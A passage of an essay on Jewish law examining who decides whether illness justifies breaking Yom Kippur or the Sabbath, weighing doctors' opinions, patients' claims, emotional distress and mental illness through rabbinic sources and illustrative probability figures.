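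Melamed therefore wants patients to ask a "God-fearing" doctor, by which he means a moral person who decides responsibly and takes both the day and human life seriously. The doctor need not wear a particular kind of head covering or even be Jewish. Patients, for their part, must describe their condition accurately, because the doctor depends on what they tell him. If a patient presses for permission to eat, the doctor may conclude that he is seriously unwell and give it. Melamed puts most of the blame for the resulting mistake on the patient who misrepresented his condition.

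Melamed suggests that a doctor who is unsure whether a patient must eat on Yom Kippur ask himself whether he would drive ten minutes that day to tell the patient to eat. Giving this advice is easy and protects the doctor from blame, so he may be tempted to give it to everybody. Driving would require him to violate Yom Kippur himself, which he would probably do only for a patient who worried him.

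But the test works only for a doctor who would be reluctant to drive on Yom Kippur. It is little use to a Jewish doctor who drives every Yom Kippur, and even less to a non-Jewish doctor, who isn't bound by the day's restrictions. Melamed accepts non-Jewish doctors if they are trustworthy, so he must be relying on something else to keep their advice proportionate to the danger. They could perhaps ask themselves whether they would get up at three in the morning for the same case.

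A patient who was told to eat on Yom Kippur by a doctor he shouldn't have relied on must try hard to consult a better one before the fast. If he hasn't done so by the time the fast begins, Melamed tells him to follow the advice and eat. Even if the advice was careless, it may have been right, so fasting might endanger his life.

An example with invented figures supports this. Suppose that 2% of patients like the father are in danger, and that an overcautious doctor tells 95% of the safe patients to eat and misses only one in a thousand of those in danger. If he tells the father to eat, the chance of danger rises only from 2% to about 2.1%. The advice is nearly worthless as evidence, but 2% was already well above the one-in-a-thousand risk that people generally think is enough to set the law aside. If the father ignores the doctor, he is still sick and has nobody competent to say that he is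 safe. If the same doctor says that he can fast, the chance of danger falls to about 0.04%, so this doctor's reassurance is much stronger evidence than his warnings.

### Alternative practitioners

Melamed lets conventional doctors outweigh alternative practitioners because the doctors are more numerous and rely on comprehensive research. Shneur Zalman's rules offer a simpler argument that doesn't require counting the two groups or comparing their research. Under his rules, two doctors prevail over a hundred others because the two know medicine. If alternative practitioners don't know medicine, they are laymen who say they recognise the illness, and a layman can't contradict an expert. The rules also imply that a practitioner's warning is worth heeding when no doctor is available, just as a neighbour's would be.

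A practitioner has less authority when he prescribes a remedy than when he prescribes food. People know what food does for a weak man, but Shneur Zalman allows a breach of the Sabbath for a treatment only if everyone knows it works or an expert directs it. A household could therefore be allowed to act on a herbalist's warning that the father is in danger, but not to boil the herbalist's own mixture for him.

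If the practitioner convinces the patient of the need to eat, the patient may eat because he himself says he needs to. This does not give the practitioner any authority.

### Whether doctors know or only raise a doubt

Even an honest and skilled doctor may be wrong because medicine itself is wrong. The rabbinic debate about this began with a case about menstrual blood, not danger to life. In the Talmud, the Sages consult doctors about a woman passing red clots. She would be forbidden to her husband if the blood was menstrual, but not if it came from a wound. The doctors say she has a wound, and the clots are then soaked in water as a test.

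Netanel Auerbach explains that the test puzzled later readers because it seems unnecessary if the Sages believed the doctors. Some thought that the doctors had carried it out themselves and that the Sages had trusted them throughout. On that basis Joseph Colon, a fifteenth-century Italian rabbi, let women rely on doctors in matters of ritual purity. Others, including Isserles, thought that the Sages had tested the clots because a doctor's word was not enough. Yet Isserles allows a patient to be fed on Yom Kippur even when equally many doctors disagree. The two positions are consistent because a doctor's word may be too uncertain to permit what the Torah forbids in the woman's case but still be enough where the law requires only a doubt.

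Moses Sofer regarded all medical opinions as estimates. In his view, doctors reason from what usually happens, but each body behaves differently, so he wouldn't rely on them entirely unless they had closely examined the patient. The same difficulty arises with software that advises doctors by comparing a patient with thousands of others. Ben-Zakai (2026), in *האם ניתן להסתמך על נתוני העתק (Big Data) בדיני נפשות כברפואה*, a Hebrew doctoral thesis on whether big data can be relied on in matters of life and death, notes that these tools seem to fit treatment to "average" patients, when good care depends on the individual. The medical staff Ben-Zakai surveyed thought the tools made a doctor more credible, but when the software and the doctor disagreed, they wanted the doctor to follow his own judgment and consult a senior colleague.

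Jonathan Eybeschutz, an eighteenth-century authority, trusted doctors about the outside of the body, which they could see, but not about the inside, where they were guessing. Shalom Mordechai Schwadron later replied that instruments had removed this difference. Netanel Auerbach concludes that a doctor is believed when he relies on direct sight, internal images or blood tests. This helps determine whether a woman has a wound, but it helps less with the fast, because a blood test shows the state of the father's kidneys today, and his doctor still has to predict how a day without water will affect them.

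Abraham Isaac Kook, the first Ashkenazi chief rabbi of Palestine, went furthest in distrusting doctors. In a responsum about drawing blood from a circumcision wound by suction, he observes that one generation of doctors lays down a principle and the next finds it worthless, and concludes that "all their statements have the status of doubt". Abraham's *Did Rabbi Kook Adopt Postmodernism?* answers a reader who quotes this responsum. In another passage, which a reader quotes in Abraham's *The Sages and Medicine*, Kook calls the Sages' words certain and the physicians' words doubtful, and says that a doubt can't override a certainty.

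The reader objects that an uncertain science can still be right far more than half the time, and asks whether rabbis would refuse to settle an inheritance on DNA evidence. Abraham replies that Kook meant only that medicine wasn't certain enough to justify departing from the Sages' instructions, not that it had even odds of being right.

How much this matters depends on what the doctor says:

| The doctor says | If his word is knowledge | If his word only raises a doubt | Ruling |
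|---|---|---|---|
| The patient is in danger | Eats | Eats | Eats |
| He knows the illness but is unsure of the danger | Eats | Eats | Eats |
| There is no danger, and the patient doesn't know | Fasts | The doubt remains, so he eats | Fasts |
| An internal wound doesn't require breaking the Sabbath | Keep the Sabbath | The presumption of danger stands, so break it | Keep the Sabbath |
| A precaution that the Sages required is unnecessary | Drop it | Keep it | Keep it, according to Kook |

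In the first two rows the dispute makes no difference, because a doubt about danger to life is enough to set the prohibition aside. In the third and fourth, the rule in the codes is to act on a doctor's reassurance even though it may be wrong. This is hard to avoid, because if reassurance never removed a doubt, no sick person who had once worried about fasting could be told to fast.

The fourth row is awkward for Kook, because the presumption that internal wounds are dangerous also comes from the Sages, yet a single doctor can set it aside. Most likely, the presumption was meant only for households that had no better information. The suction in circumcision, by contrast, was a standing instruction, which the Talmud justified by the danger of leaving it out. A doctor who calls it unnecessary is therefore denying a danger that the Sages affirmed. A doctor who warns that it can infect the child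 raises a harder problem, because either choice may then be dangerous, and Kook ranks the older warning above the newer one. Abraham regards the suction as a health measure rather than a religious requirement, and would let people change it even on uncertain medical evidence.

### What the doctor decides and what the rabbi decides

A doctor can say what is wrong with the father and how likely he is to get worse, but the law determines how great a risk must be to set the fast aside. Rabbis need some medical knowledge to apply that law, and Maimonides required the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient high court, to have it. Sefaria's *Tziunei Maharan on Mishneh Torah* explains that the judges needed it to estimate whether a blow was deadly and to rule on feeding the sick on Yom Kippur.

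Many rulings mix the medical question of how dangerous a condition is with the legal question of how much risk the law accepts. Shneur Zalman lists "a very high fever" as a danger to life, together with a lower fever that comes with shivering, but not ordinary malaria, in which the patient first feels cold and later grows hot. A thermometer can show that a patient's temperature is 39.5 degrees, and a doctor can say how often people with that fever die, but whether it counts as "very high" depends on how much risk the law accepts. Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, a leading Jerusalem authority of the twentieth century, set the standard at a risk that most people would fear and avoid, which neither doctors nor rabbis have special expertise in judging.

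Modern rabbis tend to leave both questions to doctors. Berger observes that they give the medical profession almost "carte blanche" to decide what threatens life, without comparing the patient's illness to the cases in the codes. Melamed explicitly addresses his rules to doctors. The *Mateh Ephraim* gives the rabbi more control by letting him decide how far to believe a particular doctor.

Melamed cares about the doctor's character because the doctor decides both how likely harm is and how much risk is too much. When the rabbi asks whether the father is in danger, the doctor's attitude to Yom Kippur will affect how much risk he accepts, and so his answer. If the rabbi asks only how likely the father is to collapse, any honest and competent doctor can answer, including one who thinks fasting is foolish. The rabbi must then decide whether a chance of, say, one in five hundred is enough to count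 as danger, and the codes give him no figure.

That division of labour requires time to consult both men. If the father suddenly turns grey, whoever is at his bedside has to answer both questions at once. Because the law condemns people who stop to ask permission, they should treat their doubt as danger.

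## Where the patient's claim stops prevailing

If a patient asks for food, a hundred doctors who say he doesn't need it can't overrule him. They may be able to if they say the food will hurt him. Rabbis have also limited the patient's authority when he wants a treatment that doctors think useless, and when he has a history of needless worry. But they have extended it by letting people break the Sabbath for something that only calms a patient.

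### Food and medicine that would do harm

Two of Shneur Zalman's rulings seem to conflict over whether a patient prevails when doctors say that what he asks for will harm him. In *Section 618 Laws Relating to a Sick Person on Yom Kippur*, he rules that a patient who asks for food should be fed even if the doctors say it will harm him. In *Section 328 The Laws Governing Care for the Sick on Shabbos*, a patient who asks for a particular medicine prevails if the doctor calls it unnecessary, because his heart knows its own bitterness, but the doctor prevails if he says the medicine will harm the patient. A note in *Illnesses which require a Doctors evaluation* compares the two rulings and leaves the conflict unresolved, with the usual rabbinic formula for a matter that needs more study.

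Ganzfried, in *Kitzur Shulchan Aruch*, gives the same two rules for medicine. Later authorities disagree about food. The Mishnah Berurah follows the patient, as Shneur Zalman does. In *Who Determines Danger?* Melamed follows the doctor if the doctor thinks eating would endanger the patient's life. He cites the Arukh HaShulchan, Yechiel Michel Epstein's late nineteenth-century code, and Shemirat Shabbat Kehilchatah, Yehoshua Neuwirth's standard modern guide to the Sabbath.

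The authorities may disagree partly because they have different degrees of harm in mind. Shneur Zalman may have been thinking of a meal that gives a weak man cramps, rather than one that could kill a man with a blocked bowel. That would bring him closer to Melamed, but it wouldn't reconcile his own two rulings, because he uses the same Hebrew word for harm in both.

The difference between food and medicine explains more. A patient who asks for food on Yom Kippur knows that he will break the fast himself, so his request is strong evidence. He also knows food from daily experience and can stop when he has had enough. A man who asks for a drug may never have taken it, and he can't take it back once he has swallowed it. But none of these texts gives this explanation, and it doesn't apply to the man with the blocked bowel, who can feel his hunger but not what food will do to him.

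The formula for deciding when to feed the father left out the risk of eating. Suppose fasting would kill him with probability *p* and eating would kill him with probability *q*. If a life is worth a thousand times as much as the fast, feeding him is better only when *p* exceeds *q* by about one in a thousand. On the invented figures used earlier, a patient who claimed need against one doctor's denial had a 0.2% chance of being in danger, which was enough for him to eat. But if the doctor is right that eating carries a 1% risk of death, eating is five times as dangerous for the father as fasting. Shneur Zalman's ruling on food can hold only if the harm from eating is minor or the patient's claim is much stronger evidence of danger than those figures implied.

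### Treatments that doctors call useless

A patient's claim may not prevail when doctors think the treatment he wants will do nothing. Melamed reports a ruling from the Biur Halacha, the longer notes published with the Mishnah Berurah by the same author. It applies when doctors know the disease and its treatment, but the patient demands something else that they consider ineffective. The doctors' judgment then prevails if someone other than the patient would have to break the Sabbath to supply it. Melamed himself sets a looser condition, letting the patient prevail as long as his claim has some logic to it.

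This is consistent with Shneur Zalman and Ganzfried, who follow the patient when the doctor calls a medicine unnecessary, because "unnecessary" is a different objection from "useless." Suppose the father has a fever and asks for an antibiotic. One doctor says that the infection is mild and he will recover without it. The father may feel that he is much sicker than the doctor thinks, and he may be right. If another doctor says that he has influenza, a virus, on which antibiotics have no effect, how sick the father feels has no bearing on whether the drug would work.

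A request for food also rests on two beliefs, that the patient is failing and that food will help. He feels the first, and nobody at the bedside disputes the second, because everyone, including him, has learned it from experience. When he asks for a drug, others often dispute that it will help, and his heart's bitterness is no evidence that it will. But some patients do have evidence, such as a woman with asthma who has used the same inhaler hundreds of times and knows that it eases her breathing within minutes. Her knowledge is closer to the hungry man's than to that of someone who has read about a cure, so a rule that treated every request for medicine as mere belief would be unfair to her.

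Doctors can also be wrong when they call a remedy useless. Kook distrusted medicine as a whole, and *Against Medical Advice* explains that in his view the Torah permitted healing because people had no alternative. A patient could cite Kook against his doctors, but Kook's doubt also applies to the remedy the patient wants. A remedy that the doctors have rejected will also usually fail Shneur Zalman's test, because it is neither common knowledge nor directed by an expert.

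### Who has to break the Sabbath

The Biur Halacha's ruling applies only if someone other than the patient must do the forbidden work. Melamed connects this with Eliezer Waldenberg, a twentieth-century Jerusalem authority on medical questions, who wrote that a patient may sometimes break the Sabbath for himself when a doctor may not do it for him.

Suppose the father is certain that he needs a herbal drink and wants his daughter to light the stove. He can go by what he feels in his body, but she has only his word and the doctors' opinion that the drink does nothing. Each can reasonably act on the evidence they have, so he could be justified in lighting the stove while she would not be. But other people can't refuse whenever they have only the patient's word. For an external wound, Shneur Zalman has them break the Sabbath as soon as either the patient or an expert says it is necessary. The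 daughter may refuse only because the doctors know the disease and her father is in no position to contradict what they say about the drink.

Once people accept that there is a danger, they also have to decide who will do the work. Nachmanides, in the treatise on Sefaria, doesn't give it to non-Jews or children, because bystanders might conclude that the law permits such work only reluctantly and then neglect a patient when no non-Jew or child was there to help. Shneur Zalman repeats the argument but reports a stricter custom in his region, where people asked a non-Jew if this caused no delay at all. If going without a remedy wouldn't endanger the patient, they asked a non-Jew even if he might be a little slow.

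This custom gives a household an option between full compliance and refusal. The daughter might be unwilling to light the stove herself for a drink that seems pointless, but she could ask a non-Jewish neighbour to do it. The custom also carries the danger Nachmanides feared, that a family used to waiting for the neighbour may do so even when delay would endanger the father.

Ganzfried tries to remove the fear of having broken the Sabbath for nothing. He describes a patient whose doctor has prescribed one fig. Ten people run out and each picks one, and all ten will be rewarded, even if the first fig cures the patient.

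### The patient who always expects the worst

Melamed makes an exception for a patient with a history of excessive fear. If the person treating him is certain that he is in no danger, he shouldn't eat on Yom Kippur. But he may still eat if, after considering the doctor's opinion and his own tendency to worry, he remains sure that he must.

The exception has to be narrow because, in some medieval copies of the Talmud, Yannai's ruling is meant to protect a patient whom others might dismiss as merely terrified. Melamed's patient differs because people know his history and don't just suspect him of being afraid because he is ill.

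A history of false alarms makes a patient's claim weaker evidence. Suppose an anxious man asks for food in 95% of the fasts that would endanger him and in 90% of those that wouldn't, so his request barely changes the odds. If 2% of patients like him are in danger, and a doctor's denial divides the odds by 30, as in the earlier example, his chance of danger after both statements is about 0.07%, the same as for a patient who says he doesn't know. This is just below the one-in-a-thousand threshold at which people would feed him. If an ordinary patient had made the same claim, the chance would be 0.2%.

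Asking a patient to consider his own habit of worrying works like reminding him that today is Yom Kippur, since both should remove requests that he himself recognises as habit. The question about worrying is less reliable than the reminder because an anxious person can know that he worries too much and still be unable to tell which worries are justified. Melamed accepts this risk when the patient acts for himself, and cites Waldenberg in that context.

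### The blind woman's lamp

A patient's fear can also be a reason to do what he asks. In the Talmud (Shabbat 128b), a friend may light a lamp on the Sabbath for a woman in labour, even if the woman is blind. The lamp settles her mind because she reasons that her friend will see what she needs and do it. "Settling the mind" became the name for acts that calm a dangerously ill person whose distress might make the danger worse.

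The Tosafists, medieval French commentators, saw that if keeping a patient calm justifies breaking the Sabbath, people would hardly need experts to decide who eats on Yom Kippur. Their answer, translated in *Emotions in Halakha Session 5* (Sutton, 2023), is that a woman in labour is in more danger from the fear that people aren't looking after her properly than a sick person is from hunger.

Yehuda Herzl Henkin, a modern Israeli rabbi, gave a physical reason for this. A sick man can lie still while others treat him, but a woman in labour has to push and rest at the right times. If she is too frightened to follow the midwife's instructions, she exhausts herself and may die. Henkin therefore thought a husband was obliged to be in the delivery room if his wife was afraid to be without him.

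Moshe Feinstein considers a woman who wants her husband or mother to travel with her to the hospital on the Sabbath. He notes that her case differs slightly from that of the lamp. Anyone would worry about giving birth in the dark, and even if the midwife says she can manage, the woman is entitled not to believe her. Travelling alone in a taxi gives her less reason for fear. Yet if she is still afraid after people have explained this, Feinstein requires somebody to go with her, because he doubts anyone would rely on fine distinctions when a life might be at stake.

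Feinstein accepts that the woman's fear about the taxi may be groundless, but he acts on it because the fear is real and could harm her. The father's claim of need would fail if someone could show that he had mistaken his condition, but hers would stand even if her fear were shown to be groundless. Wosner, an Israeli authority who died in 2015, similarly lets a woman in labour travel to a more distant hospital if she believes, even wrongly, that it will treat her better. He does not extend this permission to a mere indulgence.

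Other rabbis extended the permission to light a lamp to all dangerously ill patients. The Yeshivat Har Etzion lecture *Morale as a Halakhic Consideration (2)* quotes Simeon ben Zemach Duran, who around 1400 allowed people to light a lamp for a sick blind man and to do other forbidden work that would settle his mind. According to the Biur Halacha, this ruling depends on a minority view and people shouldn't rely on it.

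Most modern authorities take a middle position by dividing distress into two kinds. Henkin separates a patient's fear that he will die from his distress that people aren't carrying out his wishes. Only the first can justify breaking a Torah prohibition. For the second, he cites the Talmud's ruling that a dying man may transfer property on the Sabbath by a symbolic act so that he doesn't become distraught. In that case the rabbis suspended only a prohibition of their own. Nishmat Avraham, a modern medical commentary on the Shulchan Aruch, draws the line by whether refusing the patient would put him in greater danger or only make him sad.

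The second test is better, because a patient's wishes and his health aren't always separate. A man who learns that nobody has sent for his estranged son may stop eating, although he was never afraid of dying. Henkin's test would class his distress as the lesser kind, even though it has become dangerous. The lecture also reports an exchange about a woman who wants classical music during labour. Aharon Lichtenstein, who headed the yeshiva, thought it absurd that anyone would turn on a radio for her. His student still thinks turning it on would be permitted if she needed the music.

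Sometimes the patient doesn't have to ask. *General rules regarding the treatment of patients*, which summarises Neuwirth's guide, tells attendants to break even Torah prohibitions if a seriously ill patient would otherwise believe he wasn't getting the best care and become dispirited. The person doesn't always have to be ill already, either. The Talmud tells people to break down a door if a small child is locked behind it, because the child is terrified, and the Mishnah Berurah doesn't let them wait for the key while they distract the child by rattling nuts. Wosner extends this to a panic-stricken adult. In such cases the rescuers judge the danger from the signs of terror, without anyone's testimony.

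### Bringing a relative on the Sabbath

In 1986 a man who had just had open-heart surgery felt unwell and asked for his son, who would have had to drive to the hospital on the Sabbath. Zalman Nehemiah Goldberg, a Jerusalem rabbi, allowed the journey only if the son was certain that it would help to save his father's life. Greenberger and Mor (2016), in *Should Sabbath Prohibitions Be Overridden to Provide Emotional Support*, find this surprising, since the patient's word is enough when he asks for food or medicine. The rulings they collected, with Feinstein's added, differ over who must say that the relative's presence matters:

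| Authority | Patient | Whose word permits a breach of Torah law |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | Man after heart surgery | The son's, if he is certain |
| Epstein, Waldenberg | Any seriously ill patient | A doctor's |
| Wosner | Any seriously ill patient | A doctor's |
| Yosef | Seriously wounded soldier | The soldier's own |
| Feinstein | Woman in labour | Her own |

Waldenberg explains that medical treatment acts directly on the illness, whereas a visit only improves the patient's mood, so a doctor has to connect the mood with the danger. Another responsum, *Nefesh Hayyah*, requires some objective evidence. Greenberger and Mor suggest that its author may have thought an emotional patient could ask for his son without believing his life depended on it. This is plausible, but a patient who says only "Give me food" hasn't claimed that his life depends on it either. The difference must be that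 everyone knows a sick man can die for lack of food, while few people think he can die for lack of a visitor.

Greenberger and Mor, who both work in nursing, collected medical evidence that being left alone might endanger a patient's life. Among 1,290 patients who had coronary bypass surgery, those who agreed with the statement "I feel lonely" were less likely to survive the next thirty days, even after the researchers allowed for other risks. In an intensive care trial, patients with restricted visiting hours had twice the risk of major cardiovascular complications as those whose families could visit freely. In the restricted group 5.2% died, compared with 1.8% in the other group.

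The difference in deaths is weak evidence because, in groups of 115 and 111 patients, these percentages amount to about six deaths and two, which could easily be chance. The complications are stronger evidence, but the trial compared visiting rules for a whole stay, while Goldberg had to decide about a single journey that the son could make after nightfall. Even so, the law requires very little danger. If coming a few hours earlier saved one patient in five hundred, the risk of waiting would exceed the one in a thousand that people generally think is enough, and no study of this size could detect such an effect.

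Ovadia Yosef, a Sephardic chief rabbi of Israel, compared the wounded soldier to a woman giving birth and didn't require anyone else's opinion. If Henkin is right about why labour is special, the comparison is loose, since the soldier doesn't have to push. It works better if the point is that terror can kill a badly injured person. Shlomo Zalman Auerbach went further about pain, according to Tzohar's *Providing Treatment for the Relief of Suffering on Shabbat*. He held that anything which refreshes and calms a dangerously ill patient may prolong his life a little, so people must always treat such a patient's pain. Yet Greenberger and Mor report that he wouldn't let anyone deliver a newspaper or turn on a radio for a patient. A newspaper could presumably calm some patients, so he probably thought some limit was needed.

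The rabbi and physician Mordechai Halperin, after reviewing these opinions, told relatives who are called to a bedside on the Sabbath to go at once. A son can give the staff his father's medical history, notice when something is wrong, and hold his hand. He shouldn't stay at home working out which of these the hospital needs.

### Ibn Zimra and the medicine that calms

David ibn Zimra (1479–1573), who led the Jews of Egypt, used the blind woman's lamp to decide a case in which a patient says he will die without a certain drug and a doctor says he doesn't need it. Ibn Zimra tells people to break the Sabbath to supply the drug. He argues that if they may light a lamp merely to settle a woman's mind, they may certainly break the Sabbath for a man who says he needs the drug and would go out of his mind without it.

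The ruling thus has two grounds. One is that the patient may be right about the drug, which credits him with knowing a fact. The other is that even if he is wrong, refusing him would cause a dangerous panic. The second ground would cover even a useless drug, provided it did no harm, and Greenberger and Mor say that Ibn Zimra required the doctor to confirm that it was harmless.

Maimonides had already permitted people to whisper a charm over a dangerously ill patient who insisted on it, although he regarded whispering as a superstition that cured nobody. Henkin cites a related case in which Maimonides allowed the charm for a man bitten by a snake, to settle his mind and strengthen his heart.

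The Biur Halacha's ruling on useless treatments therefore can't settle every case. If the father merely believes in his herbal drink, his daughter may refuse to make it. But if her refusal throws him into a panic that could stop his heart, the panic is a new danger, and the drink may be the quickest remedy. Ibn Zimra would let her make it, while Epstein would want a doctor to say that the panic was dangerous.

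She might also consider giving him plain tea and saying it was the herbal drink. Abraham Gombiner, a seventeenth-century Polish commentator, similarly asked why people don't just tell the blind woman that they have lit the lamp. He answered that she may sense the flame or find out in some other way. The father could probably taste the difference, and after catching his daughter in one lie, he might not believe her when she told him he was safe.

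### HaLevi and the choice of homeopathy

Hayim David HaLevi, a chief rabbi of Tel Aviv in the late twentieth century, allowed a young man who refused chemotherapy to choose homeopathy instead, reasoning that the heart knows its own bitterness. The bioethicist Daniel Sinclair describes this as deference to the patient's "subjective wishes and impressions".

HaLevi applies the verse more broadly than anyone had before. On Yoma 83a, it supports letting a patient break a fast to get food that might save him. Here, it supports letting a young man decline treatment that his doctors think might save him. His request for homeopathy is a claim of need, but his refusal of chemotherapy is a denial of need, and Yannai ruled that a doctor's warning overrides a denial. HaLevi's conclusion follows from the Talmud's rule only if one considers the request and ignores the refusal.

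He also couldn't feel whether homeopathy would shrink a tumour. He could know how much he dreaded chemotherapy, and perhaps whether he could bear months of it. That knowledge is relevant to whether the treatment is worth having, but somebody still has to weigh the suffering against the chance of a longer life, and HaLevi left this to the patient. His ruling is therefore a much better precedent than Mar bar Rav Ashi's for Berger and Cahan's right of self-determination, because HaLevi respected the patient's choice.

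How far the precedent extends depends on what chemotherapy offered the young man. If it offered a small chance of remission and certain misery, he was choosing between two poor options, and the rule that a doctor's warning prevails was never designed for that choice. If it offered a good chance of a cure, he resembled the father who says he can fast when his doctor says he can't, and in that case the codes require following the doctor.

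## When mental illness counts as danger to life

Severe depression doesn't appear on a scan, unlike the tumour of the young man who refused chemotherapy, and almost all the conditions that Maimonides and Karo list as dangerous are bodily. A rabbi who wants to break the Sabbath for a patient with a mental illness has to show that the illness can kill, or that it threatens something the law values as highly as life. He also has to decide whom to ask. The law trusts a patient's own judgment when he asks for food, but a mental illness may impair that judgment.

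### A lamp put out because of an evil spirit

The oldest text is in the Mishnah's tractate on the Sabbath (2:5). A person who puts out a lamp isn't liable if he did it from fear of non-Jews or robbers, because of an "evil spirit", or so that a sick person could sleep. He is liable if he did it to save the oil, the wick or the lamp. The translation in *Mishnayos Shabbos Perek 2 Mishnah 5* explains the evil spirit as depression, which makes a person prefer to sit in the dark. According to Sheilot, Maimonides' commentary on the Mishnah similarly identifies it as melancholia, an illness whose sufferers stop behaving as other people do, cannot bear light or company, and find relief in darkness and solitude.

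"Not liable" usually describes an act that is still forbidden. The Talmud argues that here it means permitted, because the sick person who needs sleep must be dangerously ill. Rashi, the eleventh-century French commentator, seems to apply this to the evil spirit too.

How much the Mishnah proves depends on an ancient dispute about putting out a lamp only to make the room dark. Rabbi Yehuda considers this a full breach of Torah law, and Rabbi Shimon considers it a lesser one. If Yehuda is right, only danger can explain the Mishnah's exemption, but if Shimon is right, the exemption may cover people whose illness is not dangerous. In Sefaria's *Beit Yosef, Orach Chayim 278:1*, Karo notes that the fourteenth-century code he is explaining follows Shimon, while Maimonides follows Yehuda. Since Maimonides also identified the evil spirit as melancholia, his position implies that the melancholia exempted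 by the Mishnah is dangerous.

A Talmudic passage (Ta'anit 22b) gives more direct support by grouping a person pursued by an evil spirit with a besieged city and a sinking ship. Later authorities let people cry out in prayer on the Sabbath in all three cases. Rashi explains that a demon has entered the man and he may run off and die in an accident. The Ran suggests that he has an illness that endangers him that day.

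The Mishnah describes a man who puts out a lamp because he can't bear the light, and it mentions no expert or bystander who assesses him. Hershel Schachter, a leading rabbi at Yeshiva University, similarly relied on the sufferer's own judgment during the pandemic, when people living alone faced three consecutive days of festival and Sabbath with nobody else to ask. According to Friedman's *Mental Health Risks Override Shabbos (Shabbos 29)*, Schachter ruled that anyone in the slightest doubt of danger, including from anxiety, must pick up the telephone.

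### The man who had sworn not to gamble

The first full ruling on a mentally ill patient is number 281 in a collection of responsa printed under Nachmanides' name, though Solomon ibn Adret, known as Rashba, wrote nearly all of them. Kestenbaum's auction catalogue entry *Teshuvoth Shailoth LeRabbeinu Moshe bar Nachman* (2021) puts the exceptions at five or six.

A man had sworn in public never to take part in a game for money. He later went mad and partly recovered, though he sometimes relapsed. One day people played in front of him and he felt better. The question was whether this was a reason to release him from his oath.

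Ibn Adret argued from the Mishnah that an evil spirit is a dangerous illness, and added that even a possible danger would be enough. He would permit the game even if it only settled the man's mind, as the Talmud permits lighting a lamp for a blind woman in labour. He still allowed it while admitting that it might not settle the man's mind.

It was therefore uncertain whether the man was in danger and whether gambling would help him. The evidence that it would help was one good day in an illness that came and went by itself. That would be a poor reason to prescribe a drug, but it is a better reason to try something calming, because the onlookers could see whether he grew calmer. A card game would probably not have met Shneur Zalman's later test for medicines.

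### Insanity as a danger to the sufferer

Grossman (2026), in *Mind Matters*, quotes two brothers in eighteenth-century Jerusalem who explained how mental illness could be fatal. Yisrael Meir Mizrachi wrote that a person who lacks understanding may kill himself. Nissim Chaim Moshe Mizrachi conceded that such a person may not be in danger of dying from natural causes, but held that he is still in danger "because he has the power to kill himself". He pointed out that people already watch and restrain patients like this, and he mentioned two women, one of whom died. The other, who had recently given birth, survived even though her relatives had not watched her properly.

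Moshe Feinstein reached the same conclusion in a responsum permitting contraception for a woman who had become insane after bearing two children, and whose doctors had forbidden another pregnancy. He wrote that insanity endangered her and her small children, and that even a patient who is harmless now may turn violent later, since nobody can guard her all the time. He also thought it obvious that she could eat on Yom Kippur, because even if the illness never killed her directly, it might lead her to kill herself or somebody else.

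The argument applies even though most people who lose their reason never kill anyone, just as the rule for childbirth applies even though most mothers survive. In effect, Feinstein and the Mizrachi brothers made insanity a condition presumed dangerous under the law, like an internal wound. A. M. Feivelson, a modern author whom Sheilot cites, asks whether insanity might itself be an internal wound, since it may come from a brain injury.

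The comparison has a complication that Feivelson isn't reported to discuss. An ordinary internal wound is no longer presumed dangerous if either the patient or a doctor says that treatment can wait. A man with a stomach wound can reasonably say that he feels well enough to wait. But it would be reckless to accept the same assurance from a patient whose illness makes him misjudge what is happening to him, so in his case only the doctor's opinion that treatment can wait could safely count.

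### Death and the loss of a mind

Feinstein and the Mizrachi brothers treat insanity as dangerous because it can lead to a death. Shmuel Wosner considered whether losing one's mind is itself enough to justify breaking the Sabbath. He ruled on the case of a person likely to lose his clarity of mind and live as a *shoteh*, someone who is legally of unsound mind and exempt from the commandments. Wosner allowed people to break the Sabbath to prevent this, on two grounds.

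Wosner's first reason was the risk of self-harm, which he assumed to exist in every such person. The second was Shimon ben Menasya's argument for breaking one Sabbath for a man so that he can keep many. The Talmud had preferred Shmuel's proof, but Wosner regarded both as true. He relied on Abraham Gombiner, who let a father break the Sabbath to save his daughter from being converted to another religion, although her life was not at risk.

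Both grounds usually lead to the same ruling, but the rulings differ when the patient is under constant watch. Suppose a man in a locked ward is becoming psychotic on a Friday night. A nurse is always beside him, and someone would have to drive to fetch the drug that might stop the psychosis.

| Patient | Risk of self-harm | Loss of future observance |
|---|---|---|
| At home, likely to lose his mind for good | Fetch the drug | Fetch the drug |
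| Under constant watch, likely to lose his mind for good | Wait, if the watch really makes him safe | Fetch the drug |
| Under constant watch, in an episode that will soon pass | Wait, if the watch really makes him safe | Little or no reason to go |
| Under constant watch, likely to lose his mind for good, and not observant | Wait, if the watch really makes him safe | No obvious reason to go |

The condition in the middle column is hard to meet. Nurses get called away, and Feinstein didn't believe anyone could guard a patient all the time. With a threshold of about one in a thousand, even a good ward might not be safe enough. The first ground will therefore cover many watched patients too, though someone has to assess how well they are watched.

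Under the last row, the law would protect a religious man's sanity but not his non-observant neighbour's, which is an ugly result. Sheilot avoids it by arguing that the neighbour may one day repent and start keeping the commandments. The argument comes from Menachem Meiri, a medieval Provençal commentator, who gave the same reason for saving a man with only a short time to live. It allows the neighbour to get his drug, but his possible repentance has little to do with why anyone would want to save him.

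Michael Abraham, answering a reader under the name Michi (2022), makes an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's piety. Jewish law lets people break the Sabbath to save an endangered eye. If that is because losing an eye counts as equivalent to a danger to life, he reasons, then losing one's sanity can hardly count for less. A reader objected that the loss of an eye is permanent, whereas a mental illness may pass. This is a fair limit on the argument, and it would exclude the patient in the third row but not the one in the fourth.

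Treatment may not be able to wait until nightfall, even though a patient's mental state usually deteriorates over weeks. According to Sheilot, even some worsening of a psychotic state can make later treatment harder.

Wosner accepted a broad category of danger but was suspicious of the people who might apply it. Grossman describes a case in which an ultrasound had shown that a fetus had fatal heart defects, and a physician said that knowing this threatened the mother's mental health. Wosner seems to have agreed that such a danger could justify an abortion in principle, and he didn't mention suicide. He refused to permit it anyway, because he saw no real sign of danger and thought that physicians sometimes "greatly exaggerate" it. He told the people around her to calm her instead. A doctor's warning about food on Yom Kippur would have prevailed without such scrutiny, but a mistaken warning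 in that case would lead only to an unnecessary meal, while here it would lead to what he called the murder of a fetus.

### From diagnoses to grades of illness

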